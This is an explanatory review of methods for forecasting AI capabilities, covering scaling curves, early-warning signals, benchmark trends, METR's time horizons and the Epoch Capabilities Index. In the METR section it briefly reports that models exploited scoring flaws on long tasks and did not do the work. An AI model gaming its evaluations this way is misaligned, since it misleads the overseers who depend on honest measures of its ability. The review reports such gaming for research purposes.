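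Some evidence suggests that models learn skills in a regular order. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters throughout their training, using 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. A simple task might be turning "run" into "running", and a combined one might also put the result in capitals. Models from different families reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders). They usually learned a combined task after the simple tasks it contained.

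Liu and colleagues also predicted a model's learning curve on a combined task from its curves on tasks that it processed similarly internally. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The method can estimate an unmeasured curve, but it can't forecast an ability that no model has yet, because it needs the other tasks' scores from the same stage of training and examples that the model has already answered correctly.

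### Chance differences between training runs

Developers usually train one model at each size, so a jump in ability between two sizes could partly be luck. A training run depends on a random seed, a number that determines the starting parameters and the order of the training text. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40 digits.

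At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, with some learning a method that worked on longer numbers and others failing almost completely. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size could therefore see a sudden breakthrough or a steady climb, depending on the random seed. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure based on the loss, so strict scoring had not caused the split.

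Repeating this with large models would be very expensive. Instead, the researchers took Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on a mix of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mix, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, the scores split into two groups, and above 20%, all copies scored about as well as guessing or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached that level in every run at 10%. But success here mostly meant learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, which is a much smaller achievement than knowing the answers.

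In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside the network for the cause of sudden abilities. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models with 160 or 410 million parameters learned it, but some smaller ones never did. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

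The jump coincided with a change in attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token affects the current prediction. Attention consists of many units called heads, and some of them had just started to focus on the tokens needed for the task. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads into the version of the model saved just before the jump. This recovered most of the missing performance, which is good evidence that learning these patterns had been the obstacle.

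If large models behave the same way, a forecast should give both the probability that a training run will produce the ability and the expected score if it does.

### Early warning from fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast when an ability would appear, using only models that didn't have it. Fine-tuning on examples of a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones. They based their forecasts on this effect. Hints have a similar effect in the forecasts by van Adrichem and colleagues.

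They describe a model's score with a line that is flat and then rises:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the slope, and E is here the loss at which the ability appears. They fine-tuned many saved versions of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C.

To forecast the ordinary model, they set D to the handful of examples that it would get in its prompt.

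They then checked the forecasts on versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value for all four benchmarks. To measure how early a forecast could succeed, they held back the later 3-billion-parameter versions. The lead was 4.3 times the compute for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of grammar) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. If compute grows fivefold a year, these leads amount to five to eleven months.

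The 0.1 tolerance is generous. By the refitted version of Hoffmann's formula, a difference of 0.1 in loss at around 10²² FLOP corresponds to a roughly eightfold difference in compute, which is more than the longest lead. This conversion is rough because OpenLLaMA used different training text. Many of the errors were also much smaller than 0.1.

A more serious limitation is that the ability did appear on all four benchmarks, so the experiment can't show how often the method would predict an ability that doesn't appear. Snell and colleagues also made one real forecast, for a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 0.16% of them. They predicted that a larger Llama 2 would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but they had no model of that size to test.

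### Early warning from inside the model

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, directly measured false alarms in forecasting induction, the ability to continue a repeated passage by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. Researchers already knew that a simpler component, an attention head that looks at the previous token, usually forms first. Howe's alarm goes off when a measure of this component passes a fixed level.

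Howe trained 45 small transformers on an artificial language. Thirty of them had two layers and differed only in their random seeds, and all 30 learned induction after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The other 15 could not learn it because they had only one layer or their text contained no repetition. The alarm went off in all 30 successful runs and in none of the other 15. Its median warning came 975 steps before the model learned induction, or about 15% of the time learning took. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

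Howe then held the rule fixed and tested it on new runs. For each run, the rule forecast a 300-step window in which induction would appear. Induction appeared within that window in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a different language.

The rule failed in two further experiments. In the first, which used a language where looking at the previous token was useful for other reasons, the alarm went off in all 10 blocked runs. Also requiring an early improvement in the model's copying removed these false alarms and gave a median lead of 1,900 steps. In the second, changing the learning rate or the amount of text per step changed the delay between alarm and ability by a factor of up to about 2.3. Howe therefore replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, predicting that the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. This prediction held in all five runs of a new test.

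| Warning sign | Models | Median or measured lead | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues, fine-tuning | Fitted at 3 billion parameters, checked at 7 and 13 billion | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | Not tested |
| Howe, precursor alone | One or two layers, first language | 975 steps | 0 of 15 |
| Howe, precursor alone | Two layers, trap language | – | 10 of 10 |
| Howe, precursor and early copying | Two layers, trap language | 1,900 steps | 0 of 10 |

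Across all the experiments, the appropriate version of the alarm raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9% (at 95% confidence).

These models are very far from the frontier. By Kaplan's approximation, Howe's first two-layer models had about 1.6 million parameters, less than a hundred-thousandth as many as GPT-3. The first OpenLLaMA version to beat guessing on MMLU was trained with about 5 × 10²² FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 10,000 times as much. Howe also found that the precursor formed before induction in published versions of Pythia and two generations of OLMo. But induction is unusually well understood. Nobody has identified a precursor for most of the abilities that worry developers, and a developer with a single frontier run has no blocked runs to show how often an alarm would be false.

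## Released models: test scores compared with training compute

Outside researchers can rarely afford to train a series of increasingly large models near the frontier, but they can test models that others have released. They collect the scores, estimate each model's training compute, and fit a curve. This observational method costs them little because others paid for the training, and it includes larger models than most experiments do. The database described on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page covers more than 3,700 machine learning models.

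Released models differ in much more than scale. A model trained with more compute usually also came out later, came from a richer developer, and had better training text and more post-training. If it scores higher, researchers cannot easily tell how much of the improvement came from the compute.

### One curve for many models

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), a study by David Owen, compares models of 36 sizes from 11 families, whose training compute spans a factor of about 100,000. Their developers had divided compute between parameters and text in different ways, so Owen used a scaling law to predict each model's loss, then calculated the "scaled compute" needed to reach that loss with the best division. Gopher was trained on too little text for its size, so its scaled compute is lower than its actual training compute. Owen then fitted an S-shaped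 curve relating scaled compute to scores on MMLU and BIG-bench.

In backtests, Owen fitted the curve to the weaker models and predicted the stronger ones. The forecasts of a benchmark's average score were off by 6 percentage points over a tenfold increase in compute. Krajewski and colleagues' ladder was off by 2 points over a slightly smaller increase. The benchmarks were different, but mixing models trained with different recipes probably makes forecasts somewhat less accurate.

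Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had far larger ones, especially on multiple-choice tasks. Like ladders, the method also needed models that had already made some progress on the task. Owen took 80% on BIG-bench as human level. His curve reached that score at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90% chance of reaching it by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, those two figures are about 16 months apart.

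### Predicting one score from others

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, relate training compute to test scores through a small set of general abilities. They took the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores on which the models differ most. The first combination gives positive weight to all eight benchmarks and explains nearly 80% of the variation. The second contrasts mathematics and programming with common sense, and the third is mostly programming. The three together explain about 97%.

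The second step relates these abilities, S, to compute within each family f:

S ≈ θ_f × log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f describe how well a family's training recipe turns compute into ability. Ten times the compute raised the first ability by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family but by only 0.17 in Pythia. The straight lines fit very well, but many families have only a few model sizes (Llama 2 has three), which makes a close fit less impressive.

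The third step predicts a new task from the abilities, using one S-shaped curve for every family. To make the curve readable, Ruan and colleagues express a model's abilities as the compute that Llama 2's recipe would need to match them. For unscrambling words, the result is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.00x − 6.11)),

where x is the base-10 logarithm of that compute in units of 10²¹ FLOP. A model equivalent to the smallest Llama 2, at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, should score 9%. Ten times as much compute gives 43%, and a hundred times gives 85%.

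To test the method, the researchers fitted it to the 47 models with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 and predicted the other 30. They chose four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. On the two arithmetic tasks, too many of the weaker models were already near perfect, so they cut the compute limit to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the eight benchmarks. The table converts their squared errors into percentage points:

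| Task | Typical error, predicting from compute | Typical error, predicting from other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1-405B. They report that the curves predicted the newer models' performance well.

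The two columns describe forecasts of different difficulty. A forecast from compute can be made before a model exists, but a forecast from test scores uses the large model's own results on the other benchmarks. To forecast an untrained model from test scores, a researcher would first have to extrapolate its abilities from the trend line for its model family, and any error in that step would carry over into the forecast.

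Ruan and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for questions about post-training and prompting. On GSM8K, for example, their curves show that writing out its reasoning raises a model's score from 6% to 17% at the level of the smallest Llama 2, and from 17% to 61% at ten times that compute. They also predicted how well GPT-4 and Claude 2 would do as agents, without knowing how much compute was used to train them. The typical error was 1.5 points on one collection of agent tasks and 6 on another, but the first test held out only two models and the second only one.

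A master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), ran a larger test, using 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-bench tasks. Kearns held out each task in turn, fitted the prediction to the lowest 80% of its scores, and predicted the rest. The mean squared error, on a transformed scale, was 3.56 using parameter count alone and 1.47 using abilities extracted by Ruan's method. Kearns's own method, which allows for measurement error, reduced it to 1.16, but the improvement over Ruan's method was not statistically significant. Parameter count, which ignores training text, is a weak baseline. It explained only 12% of the variation on one task and 52% on the most predictable.

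Kearns argues that the first "ability" is largely a proxy for model size. This is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the benchmarks measure, but less of a problem for forecasters, who need a measure that rises with scale.

Ruan's method also needs a nearly complete table of scores, but public tables are mostly empty. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the scores missing. Its method, BenchPress, uses whatever scores a model has and does better than Ruan's on this table.

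### The best scores at each level of compute

Developers may care more about what a good team could achieve with a given amount of compute than about the average model. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,400 new ones. Most of the models are post-trained versions of a smaller number of base models. Versions of the same base model can score very differently despite having the same pretraining compute.

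Quantile regression draws a curve so that a chosen share of the points, in this case 98%, falls below it, whereas ordinary regression draws one through the middle of the points. The penalty for a model one point above the curve is 49 times the penalty for a model one point below, which pushes the curve up until only about one model in fifty is above it. Zhang and colleagues preferred this to using the single best score, which could be a fluke.

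They divided the older models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period, and checked it on the next:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 56.3% | Stable |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 42.4% | Stable |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
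| MuSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Moved somewhat |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Kept rising |

"Stable" means that the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, too many newer models scored above the old ceiling, probably because post-training matters more for mathematics. Base models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, where better post-training had more room to raise scores.

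The check is fairly easy to pass, since even a flat line that ignores compute had an average error of 3.6 percentage points in the share of models below it, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. Zhang and colleagues also checked only the range of compute that neighbouring periods had in common, so the result shows that a ceiling can last from one period to the next, but not that the curve can predict a larger model's scores. Better evidence comes from the 2,400 additional models, released up to March 2026, which mostly stayed under the old ceilings except in mathematics.

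Score ceilings for a fixed number of parameters rose much more. Between the earliest and latest models, the estimated ceiling for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Longer training probably explains some of this increase.

### Practice for the test

Many developers now prepare models for the kinds of questions found in benchmarks. They may add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this practice from training on the test questions themselves and do not consider it cheating, but it makes models hard to compare.

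Researchers tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests before MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

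When the researchers gave the practice only to older models, scores rose by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, roughly the lead newer models had held. They also ran two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, in two formats. When they compared the probabilities a model assigned to the text of each answer, newer models had no clear lead. When they listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 and 11 points. Much of the lead on MMLU seems to come from skill with multiple-choice questions rather than extra knowledge.

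Adjusting for test preparation reduced the apparent progress since November 2023, measured by the best scores at each level of compute, to about a sixth of its original size on MMLU and a fifth on GSM8K. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency based on benchmark scores may therefore partly reflect test preparation. But the study covers base models from before reasoning models became common, and equal scores on two benchmarks don't rule out other advantages in newer models.

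Fine-tuning on practice examples also made scores easier to forecast. Among the older models, a linear fit to the logarithm of training compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before practice and 95% after practice on 64,000 examples. With this practice, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP instead of 1.3 × 10²². A forecaster could fine-tune every model this way first, but the forecast would then apply only to models given the same fine-tuning.

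Contamination, where test questions or close copies of them get into the training text, is a separate problem. Filters that look for matching strings of words can miss a reworded question. Zhang and colleagues looked for contamination on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held in February 2025, by comparing models' scores on it with their scores on an older test, MATH-500. Across 90 models, those released after the competition did slightly better on AIME than expected from their MATH-500 scores, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The comparison cannot rule out a modest effect, or contamination that affects both tests.

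### Guessed compute and missing models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. They analysed the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models. Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remained unexplained after accounting for date and developer as well.

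That remainder matters a lot for forecasts of a single model. Among the main developers, after the same adjustments, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On the fitted curve, that gap is equivalent to the difference between scores of roughly 35% and 65%.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. In one calculation, they compare Llama 2 70B with GPT-4.5 using log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. GPT-4.5's log-odds were 2.5 higher, and they estimate that its extra compute contributed 2.9, more than the entire difference. If so, OpenAI used compute unusually inefficiently for GPT-4.5 compared with its other models.

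However, this calculation puts GPT-4.5's training at 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP, or 4 × 10²⁷, a guess from an outside website. Epoch AI's figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ is about 60 times lower. With that figure and the same curve, compute would contribute

0.789 × log₁₀(6.4 × 10²⁵ / 10²³·⁹) ≈ 1.5,

or 60% of the rise, and GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency would disappear. Epoch AI's figure may itself be too low. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumes that the training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilization, that would be 1.2 to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even the high end, with every chip at full speed, gives only 1.4 × 10²⁷.

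Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the website's figures, and compute remained the main driver of frontier progress. But excluding those figures also removed many of the largest models. The compute figures for Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also can't be used to compare scores with compute, because Epoch AI inferred them from benchmark scores.

Other models are missing altogether because developers rarely publish failed training runs and may keep strong models to themselves. Epoch AI notes that smaller models are also less likely to have public documentation. Published scores can be selective too. Kearns cites evidence that companies distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, by choosing which results to report.

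### Which way the errors push a forecast

| Problem | Likely effect on a forecast for a larger model |
|---|---|
| Recipes improve after the researchers fit the curve | Too low |
| Compute figures leave out post-training or reasoning | Too low |
| Random errors in compute estimates flatten the curve | Too low |
| Developers withhold their strongest models | Too low |
| Weak small models are missing, so small models look better than they are | Too low |
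| Estimates of the largest models' compute are too high | Too low |
| Estimates of the largest models' compute are too low | Too high |
| Larger models are also newer, so compute gets credit for better recipes | Too high for compute alone |
| Failed runs are missing | Too high for a typical run |
| Newer models have had more test practice or contamination | Too high for ability on unfamiliar tasks |

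The size of each error is mostly unknown, so a forecaster cannot assume that they cancel out. Whether some of them matter also depends on what is being forecast. If better training recipes have always arrived together with more compute, a curve that attributes all the improvement to compute will exaggerate what a developer would gain by repeating today's recipe at ten times the scale. The curve could still predict the next released model's score fairly well, as long as recipes keep improving at the same pace. Similarly, if developers keep preparing models for MMLU, a forecast of the next MMLU score may be accurate even though the score overstates the model's ability on unfamiliar work.

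## Trends over time: extending past progress to future models

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training compute, but they do announce release dates. Some forecasters therefore plot scores against release dates instead of compute and extend the line into the future.

The date stands in for everything that improved over the same period, including training recipes and the size of training runs, so no one has to measure them. Extending the trend assumes that these improvements will keep adding up to the same rate of progress. A chip shortage or a new training method could break the trend without any sign in the past scores. A date trend also can't show how much a developer would gain by using ten times as much compute today.

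### Six routes to a forecast

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues directly compared dates with compute as predictors of model performance. They worked at MATS, a research programme, and Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour. They wanted to predict the best score any model would have reached, rather than an average model's score.

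Their six methods predict a benchmark score from either a model's release date or its training compute, in one of three ways. The simplest is to fit an S-shaped curve directly to the scores. The other two begin by predicting a measure of general ability. One uses the first of Ruan and colleagues' combined benchmark scores, and the other uses the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

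The two-step methods first predict ability with a straight line fitted only to models that set a record when they came out. They then convert that ability into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to all models.

For the backtest, they took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, and divided them into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points:

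| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasts based on release date were more accurate than those based on compute on both two-step routes, but slightly less accurate on the direct one. These averages depend on a handful of record-setting models, and some of the test periods lasted only two months. As Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge, the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts over longer periods.

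The paper's real forecasts use the second-best method, which predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date and then its benchmark score from that rating. This method was chosen because almost every leading model has an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores that the best method needs.

### How the forecasts for early 2026 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on three benchmarks for agents. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix problems reported in real software projects. Cybench consists of cybersecurity challenges. RE-Bench consists of machine learning research tasks, and a score of 1 on it matches a human expert.

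An agent's score depends heavily on the program that connects the model to its tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple program that let it run commands and edit files, and 62.2% with the best program on the public leaderboard. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for simple agents, based on their own tests of 17 models, and for the best public agents.

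| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Best agent, January 2026 | Expected date of a high score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates are for the best agents, except on RE-Bench, where the researchers had no results from more elaborate programs.

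The best-agent forecast for SWE-bench Verified was close at first. Extending its curve back from 87% in January and 90% in March gives roughly 76% to 79% for August 2025. That month, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong thread by tdo, reported an actual figure of 75%. But Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, scored 80.9%, about 6 points below the January forecast. The simple-agent forecast was about 20 points too low, since Opus 4.5 scored about 74% on the SWE-bench project's own leaderboard for one simple agent program. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because they ignored the new reasoning models. They also assumed in effect that simple agents would stay far behind elaborate ones, but that gap mostly closed.

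In February 2026, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI said the benchmark was no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI checked rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. Pimpale and colleagues' curve also assumes that a good enough model would reach 100%, which is impossible for a model that hasn't seen the problems if some correct solutions are rejected. The 6-point miss is therefore weak evidence that progress slowed.

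The other two forecasts are harder to score. Published Cybench results often allow several attempts at each problem, which makes them higher than single-attempt scores. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now combines RE-Bench with other tasks and reports one overall result called the time horizon.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Unlike a percentage score, the time horizon has no upper limit, so it can keep rising as long as METR can find longer tasks.

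The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time, h is the time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. METR first estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, which makes k about 0.8. The curve then gives GPT-5 a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

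METR's chart does not mean that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers, though Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that many people share it as if it did. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why. The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work unattended. The human times are for people who are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Real jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score.

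Plotted against release dates, the horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The speed depends on the period. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update from January, enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and gave these doubling times:

| Period | Original tasks | Updated tasks |
|---|---|---|
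| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's updated trend, which starts in 2019, kept the old estimates for the earliest models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, as of October 2026, METR's fit from 2023 onward had a doubling time of 129 days, with a 95% interval of 104 to 158 days.

### One extrapolation, two doubling times

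Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 with a time horizon of about 12 hours. To estimate when a model will reach 160 hours, or four working weeks, a forecaster first works out the number of doublings:

log₂(160 / 12) ≈ 3.7

At 196 days each, these take about two years. At 89 days each, they take eleven months. The starting point is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours:

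| Opus 4.6's true horizon | 160 hours, doubling every 196 days | 160 hours, doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | September 2028 | April 2027 |
| 12 hours | February 2028 | January 2027 |
| 66 hours | October 2026 | May 2026 |

Recent models favour the faster trend, but not decisively. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours in November 2025. Over the ten weeks to Opus 4.6, the slow trend would have raised that to 6.9 hours and the fast trend to 9.4. Opus 4.6's estimated horizon was 12 hours, which is above both figures, though its uncertainty interval includes them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, compared the same result with the long-run trend, which had implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6's estimate was already more than half of that in February.

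### Running out of long tasks

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR had few tasks that were hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those, with the rest estimated. In May 2026, METR added a warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Its page also listed several newer models without a time horizon, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. As the two trends diverged, METR could therefore no longer check them well.

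Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the model had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

The choice of tasks matters for shorter horizons too. When METR updated its tasks, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Lower estimates for old models and higher ones for new models made progress look faster.

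*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, found that the doubling time was more robust than the horizons themselves. METR ignores failed human attempts when it averages completion times. Including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all horizons are wrong by the same factor, the growth rate stays the same. The reanalysis could not rule out an error that grows with task length, which could arise if METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people.

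A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a flexible curve instead of a straight line to the relationship between human time, on a logarithmic scale, and difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4o had a horizon of about 5 minutes in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Part of the rapid growth since 2024 may have come from crossing this easier range, but that cannot explain later gains, such as the one from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

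In November 2026, METR published new measurements on much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It also described these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. One likely reason for this weakness is that reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. A trend based on checkable tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well models will do the rest of a researcher's job.

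### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines many benchmarks into one score. An average would not work, because few models have taken the same tests and some tests are much harder than others. The index instead uses the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−s(C − D))

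C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models have been tested on the benchmarks used for each. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

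Benchmarks stop being informative quickly, but a harder one can then join the index, so the scale can outlast any single test. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that a mid-2026 Anthropic model scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and that Anthropic considers the test saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish good models. On an S-shaped curve, a gain in ability that raises a score from 50% to 73% raises a score of 94% only to 98%. The gain from 94% to 98% is about seven of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, and some of the questions the model still misses may have wrong answer keys.

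Epoch AI got its trend of 14 points a year since September 2024 by fitting a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record when they came out, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It also calculated a range that should contain the next record-setting model 90% of the time if the trend continues.

The release of Claude Fable 5.2 tested that forecast. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates the release to 9 November 2026, when the trend line was at 167.9 and the range ran from about 164 to 174. Two days later, Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, put the model at a record 174. That was 6 points above the line and at the top of the range, a score the line would not reach for about another five months. A single result like that would not be very surprising even if the trend had not changed, since one model in twenty should land above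 the range. But GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it later that month, which makes a fluke less likely. The comparison is slightly inexact because Epoch AI fitted the line to the index as it stood on 1 September, and new data can shift every model's score slightly.

Alexander Barry built a Bayesian version of the index, which gives a probability distribution for each model's ability instead of a single best estimate. An extension of this version adds human results and replaces the single ability with four: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-and-answer tests. Models were already ahead of every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but experts still led on fluid intelligence. The forecast dates for overtaking the experts are uncertain, because four of ten runs of the calculation placed the human groups somewhat differently, which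 moved the dates by a few months to years.

### When the trend changes

If the ECI record had kept rising by 6 points a year, as it did before reasoning models, it would have reached about 146 by November 2026. The actual record was 28 points higher, equal to more than four years of progress at the old rate. Prediction intervals do little to account for this kind of error, because they assume the trend continues and cover only the scatter around it.

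Epoch AI looked for this trend break in its report *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, using several measures, including the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score. It found evidence that progress on the ECI and some of the other measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. By the time enough models exist to confirm a trend break, a forecaster who used the old trend line may have been wrong for a year or more.

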